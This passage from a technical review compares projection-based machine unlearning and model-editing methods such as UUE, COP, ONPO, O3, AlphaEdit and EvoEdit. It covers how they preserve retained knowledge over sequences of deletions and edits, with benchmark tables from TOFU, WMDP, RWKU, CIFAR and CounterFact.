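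Wang and colleagues removed the projection from UUE and kept the rest of the procedure. They report that usefulness and the retained score on TOFU fell substantially. Their measure of forgetting quality also fell, but it compares the model's outputs with those of a retrained model, so general damage could lower it even if the model had forgotten more.

*PURGE* reports no results for its method without projection. Its ablation table varies the forgetting target and other components, but every row keeps the projection. The results therefore show the combined effect of projection and the method's other components, which include training the model so that its outputs and internal activations on deleted images resemble its average behaviour on retained ones.

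### Do the gains reach knowledge outside the retain set?

The retained scores for GU on TOFU come from the same set that supplies its retain gradients. The usefulness score rose in 62 of the 72 comparisons. It also covers real authors and general facts, but it combines them with the retain set, so the rise could come from the protected examples alone.

Fang and colleagues report these groups separately. The table shows the share of answers that conveyed the correct information when they deleted knowledge about 10% of TOFU's authors.

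| Knowledge tested | Original model | After KUDA | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 96.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Real authors | 95.0% | 93.0% | 86.0% |
| General facts | 88.0% | 80.3% | 70.9% |

KUDA's scores fell further below the original model's outside the retain set than within it. The retrained model scored even lower on those outside questions, so by that standard KUDA did no needless damage. On general facts, the overlap in wording with the reference answers hardly changed, which suggests that the drop depends partly on how the answers are scored. Fang and colleagues did not run KUDA without projection on TOFU, so these figures do not show how much the projection contributed.

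Their harder WMDP test came close to measuring how well neighbouring knowledge is protected. They built a retain set from harmless knowledge close to the hazardous subjects and compared projection with a retain loss, but they measured retained knowledge with MMLU, which mostly covers other subjects. The 3-point gain therefore extends to knowledge outside the retain set, but it doesn't measure neighbouring biology or computer security separately.

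Wang and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set for WMDP and focused their MMLU score on topics similar to the hazardous ones. On Zephyr, UUE lowered average accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.5% to 35.4% and the MMLU score from 60.8% to 48.7%. Despite the projection, accuracy on nearby topics fell almost two thirds as much as accuracy on the hazardous questions. The MMLU score fell less on larger models, from 63.1% to 59.0% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 72.6% to 71.0% on Yi-34B.

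UUE still retained more than RMU on Zephyr, where RMU left the MMLU score at 42.4% with about the same forgetting. However, RMU may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison, since it left accuracy on hazardous biology at 40.9%, whereas Fang and colleagues reached 29.2% with RMU on the same model. Wang and colleagues also removed projection only in their tests on TOFU, so the size of its effect on these nearby topics is unknown.

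When the projection used fewer Wikipedia samples as its general text, the retained scores on TOFU stayed stable at first and fell once the set became very small. This fits the earlier results with CrispEdit.

For image classifiers, *PURGE* tested the deletion of 22 classes across five image collections. Accuracy on retained training images stayed above 96%, but those images also supplied the retain gradients, so new test images give a better indication of damage elsewhere. After the deletion of one CIFAR-10 class, *PURGE* reports a test accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 93.5% for SalUn, a rival method. Most of this gap arises because PURGE's figure includes the deleted class, on which it scored 8.4%, while SalUn's appears to exclude it. On the other nine classes, PURGE scored about 93%.

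An average over nine classes can still hide a loss in the one most similar to the deleted class. *PURGE* acknowledges this risk but does not report accuracy by similarity. The language model tests have the same gap. None of the four methods was compared with and without projection on neighbours left out of the retain set and grouped by closeness to the forget set. Without that comparison, we also cannot tell whether projection shifts damage onto unprotected neighbours, as it did in the two-parameter example.

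## What happens when deletions follow one another?

A language model usually loses more general ability when each deletion builds on the last than when each starts from the original model and forgets the same amount. Projecting each update away from earlier forget sets slows this loss, but each deletion protected this way leaves fewer directions available for the next update. In one test with 30 deletion requests, an image classifier kept the knowledge it was meant to retain but still recognised the deleted classes almost as well as before.

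### How one deletion disturbs another

Deletion requests tend to arrive one at a time. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a blogging site that trains a model on its users' posts. Some users later close their accounts and ask the site to delete their data. When a new request arrives, the site may no longer have the posts from earlier requests, so it may be unable to check how the new update affects those earlier deletions.

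A later update can strengthen or weaken an earlier deletion. Suppose the forget loss has the gradient (3, 4) for an earlier request and (4, 3) for a new one. One step of gradient ascent on the new request, with a step size of 0.01, raises its loss by 0.25 and the earlier loss by 0.24. The loss therefore keeps rising on material the model had already forgotten, which can damage other knowledge for no benefit.

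If (4, 3) belongs to a retained example instead, an ordinary training step lowers the retain loss by 0.25 and the earlier forget loss by 0.24, so training meant to repair the model also brings back deleted material. Later deletions can do this too. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) suggests that they may restore some of the parameters that earlier deletions changed.

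### Sequences compared with separate deletions

Wuerkaixi and colleagues split 20 of TOFU's invented authors into five groups of four and deleted the groups in turn, using NPO with training on a retain set. For comparison, they also deleted each group separately from the original model. They compared the two at equal forgetting, measured by how closely the model's answers still followed the deleted text. Each deletion in the sequence reduced the model's general usefulness more than deleting the same group separately, and the loss grew as the sequence went on.

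The damage accelerated in the small language model Phi-1.5. Overlap here means how similar the wording of the model's answers is to that of the deleted ones, and a score of about 0.35 counts as sufficient forgetting on the TOFU benchmark.

| Requests completed | General usefulness | Overlap on the latest request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | 0.96 or higher |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.39 |
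| 3 | 0.381 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.32 |

The fifth deletion lowered usefulness by 0.125, three times as much as the first, although it removed only slightly more. The model had also partly forgotten the later authors before they were due to be deleted. Wuerkaixi and colleagues argue that deleting them at the usual full strength is then excessive.

In a simple two-class classifier trained by gradient ascent, one deletion can provably make the next move the outputs further than it would from the original model. The proof assumes that each example in the second request has a counterpart in the first, with the same label and a relatively large inner product between the two. After T steps on n examples, the difference exceeds TC√n, where C is a positive constant that depends on the data.

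The reason is that the ascent gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. If an earlier deletion has lowered p from 0.9 to 0.5, the next step is five times as long. But the proposition is about runs with the same number of steps, whereas the runs compared in the experiment had the same amount of forgetting. The proposition therefore explains why a fixed training schedule overshoots, but not why a sequence of deletions causes more collateral damage even when the forgetting is equal.

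One remedy, Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation (ALKN), subtracts a task vector for each request. It uses softer training targets for material the model has partly forgotten, steers each request towards different parameters, and lowers the learning rate for parameters that earlier requests changed. After five requests, Phi-1.5 had a usefulness score of 0.453 and an overlap of 0.33 on the last request.

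ALKN also kept more usefulness than rival methods on a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, but it did badly in later tests on newer models. When Belieni and colleagues ran it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, usefulness fell from 0.599 to 0.004 over five requests. They point out that the effects still overlap when the parameters are separated, because every input passes through the whole network. They tried only a limited range of settings, so poor tuning may have contributed to the drop.

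### Protecting earlier deletions from later ones

Null-space projection can stop a new deletion from disturbing earlier ones if the projector protects the earlier forget sets. The model's responses to the deleted material then stay as the earlier deletions left them. This does not directly protect retained knowledge, which still needs a retain loss or its own projection.

*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces Orthogonal Negative Preference Optimization (ONPO), which projects each NPO update away from a few directions spanned by gradients saved from earlier requests. On TOFU, ONPO balanced forgetting and usefulness better than gradient ascent or NPO. The protection holds only to first order, and saved gradients can go out of date, as in Orthogonal Gradient Descent.

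Belieni and colleagues use activations instead, in a method called Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP). Their aim is to keep the forget loss of every earlier request i close to the value it had when that request ended:

|L_i(θ) − L_i(θ_i)| ≤ ε_i

Here θ_i is the model after request i and ε_i is a small tolerance. The absolute value rules out both restoring the deleted material and deleting it further. To meet this constraint, COP applies Gradient Projection Memory to the forget sets. After each request, it adds the leading new activation directions, up to a fixed limit, to those it already protects.

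During the next deletion request, COP projects the whole update away from the protected directions, including the part from the retain loss, because training on retained examples could otherwise restore deleted material.

The table shows results on TOFU for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which had a usefulness of 0.667 before any deletion. Each of the five requests covered two authors. The last column covers all deleted authors.

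| Method | Usefulness after request 1 | Usefulness after request 5 | Overlap with deleted answers after request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.224 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.641 | 0.566 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.456 | 0.21 |
| NPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.571 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.36 |
| SimNPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.38 |
| Training to refuse | 0.634 | 0.056 | 0.03 |
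| Training to refuse, with COP | 0.635 | 0.477 | 0.04 |

SimNPO gives the fairest comparison because it forgot almost the same amount with and without COP, and its usefulness was about 0.05 higher with COP. The larger gains for gradient ascent and NPO came with weaker forgetting. For NPO, the two versions already differed after the first request, when COP had nothing to protect. Belieni and colleagues chose the settings for each version separately, so projection does not explain every difference.

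On average, the deleted answers did not return even without projection. For NPO, the overlap with all deleted answers fell from 0.36 after the first request to 0.21 after the fifth. COP therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing further damage, possibly because the forget and retain sets share many directions, so protecting old forget sets also protects some retained knowledge. Removing random directions from the updates would test this explanation, but Belieni and colleagues did not include that comparison.

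On RWKU, which concerns real people, SimNPO's final usefulness was 0.720 with COP and 0.620 without it, at similar levels of forgetting. With COP, NPO gained almost no usefulness but forgot more. Part of the usefulness score comes from the questions in the retain set, so the score gives little information about unprotected neighbours.

These runs also did not meet the conditions for COP's exact guarantee, because Adam and weight decay acted after the projection. Each configuration ran only once.

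Other methods use projection to protect knowledge the model should keep. For image models, *FG-OrIU* (2025) protects both earlier deletions and the remaining classes. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2026) instead try to protect neighbouring knowledge directly, by keeping updates orthogonal to concepts close in meaning to the deleted one.

### When the room runs out

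Each protected request uses up some of a layer's input directions. COP's main experiments allowed each request up to 256 new directions per layer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 16 requests that each used all 256 and shared none would use up every direction, and the layer could not change again.

Requests that share directions fill it more slowly, because COP counts each direction only once. The table assumes that every request needs 256 directions and that, for later requests, some of these are already protected.

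| Directions already protected | New directions per request | Requests until the layer is full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 16 |
| 128 | 128 | 31 |
| 192 | 64 | 61 |
| 240 | 16 | 241 |

This delay has a drawback, because a new deletion cannot use the directions it shares with earlier ones. In the last row, each later deletion can use only 16 of the 256 directions. Closely related deletion requests may therefore become hard to carry out long before the layer is full.

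Protecting retained knowledge as well leaves even less room. If retained text takes 3,000 of the 4,096 directions, the remaining 1,096 fit only four requests of 256 directions each. A lower limit per request would fit more requests but leave more of each earlier deletion unprotected. In Belieni and colleagues' tests, raising the limit from 16 to 256 improved usefulness and hardly changed forgetting, but five requests may be too few to reveal the drawback.

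Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, tested a much smaller layer. They used low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to it. To delete a class from a CIFAR-100 classifier, they trained an adapter to recognise that class and then subtracted it from the final layer. Each new adapter had to use input directions orthogonal to those of earlier adapters. The layer has 64 inputs and each adapter uses four directions, so no orthogonal directions should remain after 16 requests.

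| Requests | Retained accuracy, ordinary adapters | Deleted-class accuracy, ordinary adapters | Retained accuracy, orthogonal adapters | Deleted-class accuracy, orthogonal adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8% | 0.0% | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 37.6% | 1.2% | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| 20 | 25.2% | 0.3% | 58.2% | 48.0% |
| 30 | 12.7% | 0.8% | 58.1% | 53.8% |

The classifier's original accuracy was about 60%. Ordinary adapters deleted the classes but ruined the classifier, while orthogonal adapters preserved it but deleted little. Running out of free directions cannot fully explain the weak deletion, because 24 should still have been free after ten requests, when accuracy on the deleted classes was already 48%. The classes may share their most useful directions, which the earliest adapters would use up.

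The measured free space also stopped shrinking at around the sixteenth request, as the simple count predicts, but it levelled off near 23 dimensions instead of zero, which the count does not explain.

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces O3, which combines orthogonal adapters with a detector that sets how strongly to apply them to each query. O3 needs no retained data, and Gao and colleagues report better forgetting and retention than with rival methods. But the original weights still contain the deleted knowledge, and a query that the detector misses can reveal it.

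Belieni and colleagues found that O3 kept a usefulness of 0.639 on TOFU with the 3-billion-parameter model, but the model still correctly predicted 91% of the word pieces in the deleted answers, down from 99% before deletion. On RWKU, O3 forgot more, but usefulness fell from 0.497 to 0.062.

### Plasticity collapse

Deletion can also weaken over a long sequence of deletions when no projection restricts it. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this "plasticity collapse" in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*. Either new deletions become less effective or previously deleted material returns.

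The theory uses a linear model. Suppose successive deletion requests share a set of directions in which the forget loss curves more steeply than the weighted retain loss. Each request multiplies the parameters' components in those directions by at least 1 + ρ, where ρ measures the difference in curvature. If ρ = 0.1, the components grow by a factor of at least 6.7 after 20 requests.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model can stay useful only if something counters this growth. Later updates might avoid the shared directions, which would weaken new deletions, or reverse earlier movement, which would undo old ones. The theorems prove the growth, but its link to these two failures rests on an informal argument.

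Shi and colleagues tested five methods on image classifiers. When each deletion request covered a random 1% of the training images, accuracy on the last forget set was on average about 33% higher than after a single deletion. They treat lower accuracy as better forgetting, but a model retrained without those images would still recognise many of them, so a rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the deletion got worse.

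Deleting whole classes gives clearer evidence, because a model retrained without a class could not recognize it at all. Three methods became less effective at deleting new classes. Random labeling and SalUn, which applies random labels to selected parameters, continued to delete new classes fairly well, but some previously deleted classes returned. With SalUn, most of the classes deleted between about the 35th and 60th requests returned.

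The updates also became smaller as new deletions weakened, and a declining share of each update lay along the main direction of all the updates. This fits the theory, but the largest updates came early and influenced that direction most, so later updates would probably align with it less anyway.

One of the weakening methods trains only on retained images and has no forget loss, so the theory's condition for growth cannot hold. A simpler explanation here is that the model already fits the retained images, so the gradients are small and further training changes it little.

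### What thousands of model edits show

Model editing replaces facts instead of deleting them, but a long series of edits raises the same problem, and researchers have tested much longer sequences. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, treat weight matrices as memories that map keys to values, as ROME and MEMIT do. They estimate the null space from the keys of 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. For a new batch of facts with keys K₁ and desired values V₁, AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

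‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where P is the null-space projector and K_p contains the keys of earlier edits. The first term stores the new facts, the second limits the size of the change, and the third discourages changes to earlier edits. The projector protects the original knowledge, but earlier edits have only a penalty to protect them.

This penalty can also block new edits. Suppose the part of a key in the null space has a squared length of 10. The first edit then achieves 10/11, or 91%, of the intended change. If five earlier edits used the same key, a new edit achieves only 10/61, or 16%.

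*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) protects earlier edits by updating the projector P. After each batch with keys K, it collects the main directions of PK in a matrix Q and replaces P with P − QQᵀ, so later edits cannot use those directions. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tested AlphaEdit over longer sequences of edits.

The table combines results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing edits. The third column shows how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The neighbouring facts concern related subjects and should not change.

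| Edits | Method and source | New answer preferred | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (Fang and colleagues) | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| 2,000 | MEMIT (Fang and colleagues) | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| 2,000 | AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues) | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| 2,000 | EvoEdit (Lyu and colleagues) | 99.7% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | AlphaEdit (Suresh and Hariharan) | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 | AlphaEdit (Suresh and Hariharan) | 69.4% | 52.9% |
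| 10,000 | AlphaEdit (Lyu and colleagues) | 66.8% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 | EvoEdit (Lyu and colleagues) | 98.3% | 63.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, which has no projection, but scores on neighbouring facts still fell by about 22 points after 2,000 edits. Fang and colleagues found that scores on six general tests held up through 3,000 edits, so the damage to neighbours did not show up in those scores. The loss does not contradict the theorem. The null space is only approximate, as it must be when superposition fills every direction, and the 100,000 protected facts may not include the neighbours.

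Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the main results at 2,000 edits and found that AlphaEdit deteriorated with further edits. The Llama model's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The exact point of failure is less certain. All four models scored about 49% on new answers after 5,000 edits, but GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000. More edits should not repair a model, so an evaluation fault may have affected some of these results. Llama's decline at 10,000 edits is more credible because two independent results agree closely.

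The researchers also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, even when their scores in the table were high. They could not determine whether the editing or the released code caused this. AlphaEdit failed to store most new facts in Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because those models arrange their layers differently.

EvoEdit's advantage is clearest for old edits. Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 edits one at a time and then rechecked the first 100. Accuracy on those facts had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. On reworded questions, it had fallen by 34% with AlphaEdit and by 7% with EvoEdit.

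EvoEdit still uses up free directions. The edited matrices in this Llama model have 14,336 inputs, and each edit adds one key per matrix, so the 10,000 edits in the test could use at most 10,000 directions, too few to fill the space. Deletion can fill it much faster, since COP may protect 256 directions for a single request.
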